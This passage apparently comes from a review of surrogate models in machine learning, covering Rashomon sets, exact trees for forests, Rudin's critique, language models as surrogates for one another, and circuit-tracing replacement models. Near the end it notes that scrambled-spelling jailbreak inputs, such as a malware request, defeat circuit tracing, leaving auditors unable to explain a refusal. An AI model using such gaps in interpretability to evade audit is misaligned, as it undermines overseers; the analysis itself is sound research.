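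This happens because the two inputs are correlated. They rise together, so nearly all the points lie in two opposite corners of the square, and agreement between the surrogate and the original model there shows only what happens when both inputs change together. Changing one input by itself usually leads to one of the other two corners, which contain almost no points.

### Counting the rivals

Breiman called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all the models whose loss is within a relative tolerance ε of the lowest loss observed. For surrogates, the loss measures disagreement with the original model. If the best surrogate has no disagreements, a relative tolerance leaves no margin, because any percentage of zero is zero. An absolute tolerance avoids this problem. With a tolerance of 1%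 of the training points, the set includes all three one-split trees.

The same thing happens when the original is a computer simulation instead of a trained model. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns that accurate surrogates of the same system can give entirely conflicting accounts of which inputs matter.

When Zhou and colleagues distilled one forest trained on breast cancer data 100 times without their stability test, the four most common tree structures appeared in 11%, 5%, 5% and 3% of runs. All four trees used the worst values of a nucleus's radius, perimeter, area and concave points, and one also used the mean number of concave points. But the features appeared in different positions, and one tree started with perimeter while the others started with radius. A reader could reasonably conclude that the forest relies on the size and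 outline of the nuclei, but not that radius matters more than perimeter.

Making the procedure reproducible didn't settle the question. With Zhou and colleagues' test for whole trees, nearly all runs produced a tree that started with radius. With the older test for single splits, the four most common structures, which together made up 43% of runs, all started with perimeter. Zhou and colleagues also fitted formulas to the forest's predictions, and 95% of those runs produced a sum of the same four features. The order of terms in a sum doesn't matter, so the order of features in a tree is partly a product of the tree format.

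One response is to report a range instead of a single surrogate. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) describes model class reliance, an interval that shows how important a variable is across all the models in a Rashomon set. In the running example, a one-split tree within the 1% tolerance may depend on x₂ completely or not at all, so the interval has its maximum width. A reader would see from this that agreement with the data does not determine the role of x₂.

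Vidal and Ferry describe algorithms that list all the small trees with nearly the lowest error. Some of these algorithms start with the best tree and stop once they have listed enough. They learn from true labels, but an analyst could give them the original model's predictions instead. The complete list is often too long to examine. With so many surrogates to choose from, someone can select one with high fidelity that makes a biased model look fair.

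### Reasons from an exact tree

An exact tree always makes the same prediction as the ensemble, but one ensemble can have several exact trees. Vidal and colleagues illustrate their method with a forest trained on the Seeds data, where the exact tree's first split differs from the first split of every tree in the forest. The splits differ because each tree in the forest starts with the split that best separates its training cases, while the exact tree starts with whichever split keeps the whole tree small, including the parts that cover cells with no cases.

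A feature's position in an exact tree is a poor guide to its importance. In the running example, the deeper exact tree tests x₁ first, but the shallowest one tests x₂ first, although changing x₂ alone affects only 2% of the training points.

The two trees also give different rules for the same applicant. For the point (2, 3), the path is "x₂ at most 6 and x₁ at most 7" in the shallowest tree and "x₁ at most 4" in the deeper one. Both rules are true of the ensemble, but a reader of the first would think x₂ mattered for this applicant.

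One way around this is to define reasons without referring to any tree. Vidal and Ferry discuss abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of facts that guarantee a prediction. A set S of features explains F(x) if

F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ with x′ⱼ = xⱼ for all j in S,

and no smaller set contained in S has the same property. To find one, start with all the features fixed at their actual values and release them one at a time. For (2, 3), releasing x₂ never changes the class, so x₂ is not needed. Releasing x₁ as well allows the input (8, 3), which belongs to the other class, so x₁ has to stay. The explanation is the value of x₁ alone, whichever exact tree the analyst uses.

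Some predictions have several minimal explanations. Suppose three trees each test a different yes-or-no feature, and all three vote for class 1. Any two votes are enough to decide the class, so there are three minimal explanations. An exact tree can stop after testing two of the features, and a reader of that path would see only one of the three explanations.

*No silver bullet* (2023) argues that even models people call interpretable, including decision trees, need explaining. It also points out that "interpretable" has no rigorous definition.

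### The function and the votes

Whether an exact tree contains all of the ensemble's logic depends on what counts as logic. The tree completely states the function from inputs to outputs, but it discards how the individual trees voted and by what margin.

No one can tell from an exact tree how close the ensemble's vote was, because two ensembles can share the tree and vote by different margins. Suppose a second ensemble consists of three identical copies of the shallowest exact tree. It gives the same class as the original ensemble on every input, so the two have the same exact trees. But every vote in the second ensemble is unanimous, while the original classifies (5, 8) by two votes to one.

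We can make the same comparison for changes to the ensemble. If we remove tree B from the original, the vote on (5, 8) becomes a tie. Vidal and colleagues' rule resolves ties in favour of class 0, so the predicted class changes. Removing one of the three identical copies doesn't change any prediction.

| Question | Can an exact tree for the class answer it? | Can the ensemble's own trees answer it? |
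|---|---|---|
| What would the class be if this input changed? | Yes | Yes |
| Which facts guarantee this class? | Yes | Yes, with a solver |
| How close was the vote? | No | Yes |
| Would the class change if one tree were missing? | No | Yes |
| How much might retraining change the prediction? | No | Approximately, given a record of each tree's training cases |

For the last question, Zhou and colleagues use a formula for the variance of a random forest's prediction at a given input:

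τ² = (k²/n) ζ₁ + (1/m) ζₖ.

Here n is the number of training cases, m is the number of trees, and each tree is trained on a random subset of k cases. The term ζ₁ is the covariance between the predictions of two trees that share one training case, and ζₖ reflects how widely the individual trees' predictions vary. Estimating ζ₁ involves checking whether trees trained on a particular case tend to predict higher or lower than the others. This requires each tree's prediction and a list of its training cases, and an exact tree preserves neither.

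An applicant who wants to know what to change needs only the function the forest computes. A bank deciding how much to rely on a refusal might also want to know how close the vote was and whether next year's forest would refuse the same applicant. If the bank sends every two-to-one vote to a human reviewer, the margin becomes part of the output because it affects what happens to the applicant. A tree that exactly reproduces only the forest's class then no longer describes the bank's whole decision, even on the view that only the function matters.

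### Rudin's argument

The best-known objection to surrogates comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin argues that an explanation that matches the original model perfectly makes that model unnecessary, because the explanation can make all the predictions itself. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs, and the person relying on it may have one of those inputs. Rudin concludes that courts and hospitals should use models that people can understand, and warns that explaining black boxes instead could cause catastrophic harm.

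Exact trees are a good test of the second half of the argument. Perfect fidelity makes the original model unnecessary for predicting the class, but it doesn't guarantee an explanation people can understand. The exact trees for the pulsar data are short enough to read, so there is little reason to keep those forests if only the class matters. For breast cancer, an exact tree could also replace the forest, but even the smallest ones have hundreds of leaves, too many for anyone to take in as a whole.

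An exact tree with thousands of leaves can still be useful for individual patients. In the shallowest exact trees for breast cancer, the longest path averages 12.5 tests. The data have nine features, so any path reduces to a rule with at most nine ranges, one per feature. A doctor could read that rule, and it would match the ensemble's prediction for every input it covers.

A computer can also search a tree that is too large to read. REASONX, State and colleagues' tool, answers questions about a decision tree when the user specifies only some of the inputs. In their example, a small tree classifies a cup of water as liquid if the room temperature plus the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 degrees. If the room is at −10 degrees, the tool can report that the water is liquid when the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. They say that when the tree is a surrogate, REASONX's answers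 apply to the original model only if fidelity is high.

The first half of Rudin's argument is harder to rebut. Even if a bank withholds the explanation whenever the surrogate and the original model disagree on an applicant, the explanations it does give can be wrong. The x₂ tree gives the right class for all 1,000 training points but the wrong advice about what to change for nearly all of them. Rudin's objection is therefore even stronger for reasons than for predictions, because a surrogate can have perfect fidelity on real cases and still give the wrong reasons.

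### Replies to Rudin

An explanation can be correct if it covers only some inputs. For example, the statement that the ensemble always predicts class 0 when x₁ is 2 is short and exactly true, but it could not replace the ensemble because it doesn't cover most other inputs. The dilemma doesn't apply to it, since the dilemma assumes that an explanation has to cover every input. According to Vidal and Ferry, logic solvers can find partial explanations like this from a random forest at a practical scale, without a surrogate.

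A surrogate can also cover only part of the input space. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, fidelity and coverage. Reducing coverage allows higher fidelity at the same complexity, or lower complexity at the same fidelity. But each explanation then applies to fewer people, and an analyst may need many of them.

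Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models, in which a short list of rules handles every input in a stated region and an opaque model handles the rest. The designers can choose what share of inputs the rules handle, weighing it against accuracy. For those inputs, the rules are the actual basis for the decision, so they can't be an inaccurate description of another model.

Other critics reject the idea that a readable model is always available. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* (2021) says that many real problems are too complex for such models. It cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors are obliged to use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque.

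The accuracy lost by following Rudin's advice depends on the problem. In Breiman's comparison, single trees made far more errors than forests at letter recognition, but only slightly more on the diabetes data. Those single trees were built with the greedy algorithm. Vidal and Ferry report that optimally built trees are often a few percentage points more accurate, but they still consider single trees rarely competitive on complex tasks. The Rashomon effect supports Rudin's advice, because if many models predict about equally well, one of them may be simple enough to read. A hospital can fit a readable model and compare its accuracy with a forest's before deciding that it needs the forest.

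Rudin's advice is also of limited use to people who don't choose the model, such as a regulator who has to examine whatever model a lender uses. *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* defends explanations as a way of questioning a model rather than justifying it. A surrogate can be useful for this even if it is wrong, provided the regulator treats it as a hypothesis. For example, a single query to the model at (2, 8) refutes the x₂ tree and shows that x₁ matters too.

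### Facts about the model and facts about the world

Even a correct account of the original model may mislead readers about the world. In the running example, a different random draw of features could have produced an ensemble that depends only on x₂ and still gives each training point the same class as the original ensemble does. The importance of x₁ is a fact about this ensemble, and the data are no evidence that x₁ matters more than x₂ to whether people repay their loans.

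*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) warns business researchers against treating explanations of a model as findings about the data. It identifies the Rashomon effect as a main reason the two can differ: models with almost identical accuracy may differ in their predictions for individual cases and in what each feature contributes. If a feature has a similar role in the explanations of several such models, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one model, although the models could still share the same error.

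A surrogate with high fidelity can also lose whatever made the original model worth using. In one of Eshbaugh's experiments, a neural network learned x·sin(x) with an R² of 0.98. A linear surrogate had an R² of about zero against the network's predictions, so measuring fidelity was enough to rule it out. Fidelity would not have revealed the problem on the insurance data, where the surrogate matched the network closely but predicted the true costs less well than an ordinary linear model. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage lay in the part of its predictions that the surrogate missed.

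The surrogate probably also copied some of the network's errors. If the network had predicted the true average cost for every combination of inputs, the linear model that best fit its predictions would also have best fit the costs, and the two linear models would have been equally accurate, apart from chance differences between samples.

Eshbaugh's housing experiment shows that you can't tell from fidelity which of the two models predicts better. The surrogate matched the network about equally well on the middle-income data and in the highest-income tenth, which neither model had seen in training. The network was more accurate on the middle-income data, with a root-mean-square error of 0.52 against the surrogate's 0.72, but less accurate in the highest-income tenth, where its error was 0.93 and the surrogate's was 0.84.

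## Surrogates for neural networks and language models

Eshbaugh's surrogates imitated neural networks, as TREPAN's trees had done in 1996. But exact trees and proofs of agreement depend on the ensemble's thresholds, which a neural network doesn't have.

### No cells and no thresholds

Each unit of a neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs instead of comparing one feature with a threshold. In many networks, the unit outputs that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into pieces and is linear on each, but the boundaries between pieces are usually slanted. If a network predicts class 1 whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 10, a tree can only approximate that diagonal boundary with a staircase. A tree that cuts x₁ into m equal strips and uses the best threshold on x₂ in each disagrees with the network on 1/(4m) of the square from the running example.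 The disagreement is 2.5% with 10 strips (20 leaves) and 0.1% with 250 strips (500 leaves), but no finite tree reduces it to zero.

There are also too many pieces to list. A single layer of n units with p inputs can produce up to

Σⱼ₌₀ᵖ C(n, j)

of them. Three units and two inputs give at most 7, while 100 units and 25 inputs can give more than 10²³. A solver can still check a small network of this kind by using a yes-or-no variable for each unit. Language models are far too large for that, and they contain smooth functions that have no linear pieces at all.

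A language model's input is also harder to split on, because it is a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), and the tokens in a vocabulary have no natural order that would give a test such as "above 4" a meaning. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts. Ozaki and colleagues could have tested every input because their template allowed only 360 sentences. For ordinary prompts, an analyst has to rely on a sample, and any limit on how often the surrogate and the model disagree applies only to prompts from the same source as that sample.

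### A tree distilled from a language model

One way to get thresholds back is to restrict the language model to a narrow task with structured inputs. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) describes a tree that, like the power-grid tree, takes over a control task. A robot in a simulated warehouse can get stuck when an obstacle is missing from its map. Every two seconds, a program compiles a report of about forty fields, such as how long the robot has stood still and what blocks its route. The language model GPT-6 Luna then chooses one of six actions: plan a new route, wait, turn, resume the old route, call a human or do nothing.

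The tree learns from these choices while the robot is running. It uses 13 features of the report, sorted into bins with edges such as "stopped for at least 4 seconds". When no rule covers a report, the language model answers it, and the answer becomes a new rule. Reports that match a rule still go to the language model until it has confirmed the rule in two separate episodes. If its answers contradict a rule three times on the same binned features, the system sends all later reports on that path through the tree to the language model.

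The system can retire a rule even if it agrees with the language model. After each episode, the simulator reruns it with one of the tree's actions replaced by doing nothing. The system retires a rule once ten of its actions have proved unnecessary or harmful and at most one has proved necessary. In all three training runs, this removed a rule that told the robot to wait for any moving pedestrian on its route. The rule had looked successful because the robot usually got going again after waiting, but most of those pedestrians would have cleared the route anyway. The system sends reports covered by a retired rule back to the language model, along with the rule's record. When Ceder and colleagues repeated the same layout several times, the language model tended to give the same answer.

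Over 200 training layouts, calls to the language model fell from 1.8 per episode in the first 25 to 0.1 in the last 25. Ceder and colleagues then ran the finished trees without the language model on 20 new layouts, all of which the robot fails without a supervisor. The trees handled an average of 18.3 correctly, compared with 16.3 for the language model alone and 18 for hand-written rules. For about 1% of reports, no trusted rule applied, and the tree did nothing because it could not refer them to the language model.

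These results provide little evidence about fidelity. Ceder and colleagues measured whether the robot reached its goal or rightly called for help, and they used the replays to remove rules that copied the language model's mistakes. Part of the tree's advantage may also come from speed, since its decisions took effect one control cycle after the report, compared with about eight for the language model's. The two confirmations are weak evidence because, even if they were independent draws, the 95% upper limit on how often the rule and the language model disagree would be 78%.

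Referring unfamiliar cases to the language model is a sensible way to handle sparse data. The frozen tree loses this protection because it outputs "do nothing" in every situation it has not learned.

### One language model as a surrogate for another

Many language models are available only through an interface that returns text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. Researchers who want to study a model's internals often use an open model instead and hope that their findings carry over to the closed one. The open model then serves as a surrogate whose only advantage is that researchers can access its internals. Nobody trained it to imitate the closed model, and it is no easier to interpret.

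Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, which form 55 pairs. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions that each come with a passage of text. For a prompt x, they computed each model's log-odds,

ℓ(x) = ln P(true) − ln P(false).

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation, r², between two models' log-odds over all the prompts. For attribution fidelity, Chlenski and colleagues deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change,

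Δℓᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x without sentence i).

If deleting a sentence lowers the log-odds from 3 to −1, a change of 4, the sentence strongly supported "true". Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between the two models' changes in log-odds over 27,516 deletions.

This tests the strongest of the three claims in the opening section, that the surrogate decides for the same reasons as the original model, if "reasons" means which changes to the input would change the output. Two language models that agree on a sample of full prompts may still disagree when a sentence is removed from a prompt, just as the one-split tree on x₂ and the ensemble can disagree when one input changes.

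Across all 55 pairs, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. Attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity for every pair. When Chlenski and colleagues deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.168.

The gap between the two medians is partly a product of pooling true and false questions. Suppose two models have average log-odds of 3 on true questions and −3 on false ones, equally many of each, and their deviations from those averages are independent with a standard deviation of 2. The models then share nothing except the answer, yet r² is 0.48. Deletions don't have this problem, because each one compares a prompt with a shortened version of itself and the common offset cancels. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 overall but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two answers. The medians over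 all pairs show the same effect:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Among questions with the same answer that both models get right, language models agree more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be, so it would be wrong to conclude that they generally agree more on answers than on reasons. Their agreement on reasons is still only moderate. For comparison, matching sentences at random, while keeping their role in the prompt and both models' answers the same, gives an r² of 0.175, and random variation between repeated runs would allow an r² of at least 0.913.

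Chlenski and colleagues also compared attention patterns, the weights that determine how much information a model takes from each earlier token. The open models' patterns agreed closely, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention to a sentence explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how another model's response changed when that sentence was deleted. Attention is never negative, so it can't show which answer a sentence supports. It explained about 20% of the variation in the size of the change, though part of that came from the question itself, which gets a lot of attention and matters a lot. Two models can therefore have similar attention patterns and still respond differently to the same deletion.

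For some prompts, an open model is a fairly good guide to a closed one. Chlenski and colleagues ranked questions by how strongly Qwen 2.5-14B's answer depended on a single sentence of the passage. In the top third, the same sentence most influenced both Qwen and GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% for the other questions. A randomly chosen sentence would have matched GPT-4o's most influential one 29% of the time in the top third, and the sentence sharing the most words with the question would have matched it 63% of the time. Qwen's confidence did not help identify these prompts.

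This is less useful to an auditor looking for errors. When one of the closed or hosted models answered a top-third question wrongly and Qwen answered it correctly, the same sentence was most influential for both models only 40% to 49% of the time. The method also works poorly when an answer is false because the passage leaves something out, since no single deletion can reveal an omission. It also needs token probabilities, which the Claude and GPT-5 families don't provide.

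### Simplified versions of a network

Researchers with access to a network's internals can build a surrogate by simplifying the network itself. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about this approach in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of nested brackets such as ([]){}, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, which it does by comparing vectors for different positions in the string.

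Friedman and colleagues simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions in which they varied most on 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. The four dimensions seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but not the finer details that the original needed for unseen patterns. Post-pruning a tree has a similar effect.

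A simplification that uses no data can also fail. In another version, Friedman and colleagues made the network take information only from the position with the highest attention weight. This version matched the original on unseen patterns but was slightly more accurate on strings nested more than ten deep. The first simplification would have led an analyst to underestimate how well the network generalises, and the second to overestimate it.

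The results were less uniform for larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. These networks had trained on Java, and their simplified versions agreed with them less on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Agreement did not clearly fall on Java code with deeper nesting. It fell most on words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one part of one network reduced agreement on such words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. All these networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

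Later work has looked for the same problem in pretrained language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examines circuits, small subsets of a network's connections that are meant to account for one task. In one test on GPT-2, a circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness score (higher is better) of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. But a circuit found on sentences with added filler scored higher on plain sentences (0.33) than on sentences with filler (0.18), so a new type of input does not always lower agreement.

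*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes readjusting the simplified description to fit a network's internal activity on new text, such as financial filings. This takes under three seconds and requires no labels. The method does require examples of the new text, so it can't show how the network will behave on inputs nobody has collected.

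### Replacement models

The most ambitious surrogates of this kind replace a large part of a language model with components that people can interpret. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, replaced the MLPs and kept the attention layers.

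The substitute is a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the output of every MLP using features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as "a number ending in 6". The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token.

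The 18-layer model still chose the same next token on about 50% of prompts with all its MLPs replaced. Ameisen and colleagues excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a much smaller model on a narrow set of tasks.

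To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors. The result matches the original exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are specific to it. The corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

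To measure how much of the result depends on the corrections, Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how the features, corrections and input tokens influence one another and the output, and compute two scores from it. Completeness is the average share of a node's input that does not come from corrections, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. In a chain of three steps where corrections supply 10% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73.

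In one example graph, the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports averages of 0.902 and 0.617 for a newer design on 100 prompts, though differences in models and prompts make these averages hard to compare with the earlier scores.

Even a perfect score would not prove that the replacement works the same way as the original. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list. Cross-layer transcoders may be especially prone to this mismatch. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a small logical model whose true computation is known. The transcoder can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations, which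 matches the model's behaviour but hides the intermediate steps.

### Testing the account by intervention

Researchers can check such an account by changing something inside the original model. If the graph shows that feature A activates feature B, which makes a word more likely, suppressing A in the original should weaken B and make the word less likely.

Ameisen and colleagues tested a graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The graph had one path for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment supports the two separate paths better than it supports a detailed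 account of how the model computes the last digit.

In broader comparisons on the 18-layer model, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions), but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The account is therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

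The tests in their case studies were fairly lenient. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a group of features together, chose the layers where the change had the largest effect, and checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so these experiments can't show how a change would have altered attention. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features for the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified that option, because that depended on the attention patterns.

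The method can fail altogether on unusual inputs. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was a correction, and they could not trace why the model refused. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual inputs like this, so the method can fail to explain the behavior that an auditor most needs to understand.

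Replacement models also vary between training runs, much as surrogate trees do. For *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) trained transcoders for one layer of the open model Gemma 3 4B more than once and looked for features that reappeared. When the transcoder had about 32,000 features, some 9,800 had a close match in another run, but when it had a million, only 22,000 did. Most of the recurring features in the smaller transcoder corresponded to single neurons of the original MLP, but fewer than half did in the largest. Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that only features that correspond to single neurons reliably reflect the original.

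They also built replacements from the original neurons, keeping only the most active ones and adding a trained linear correction. These were worse than transcoders at reproducing the MLP outputs but better at preserving the model's final predictions. Some of what a transcoder reproduces accurately therefore makes no difference to the model's predictions.
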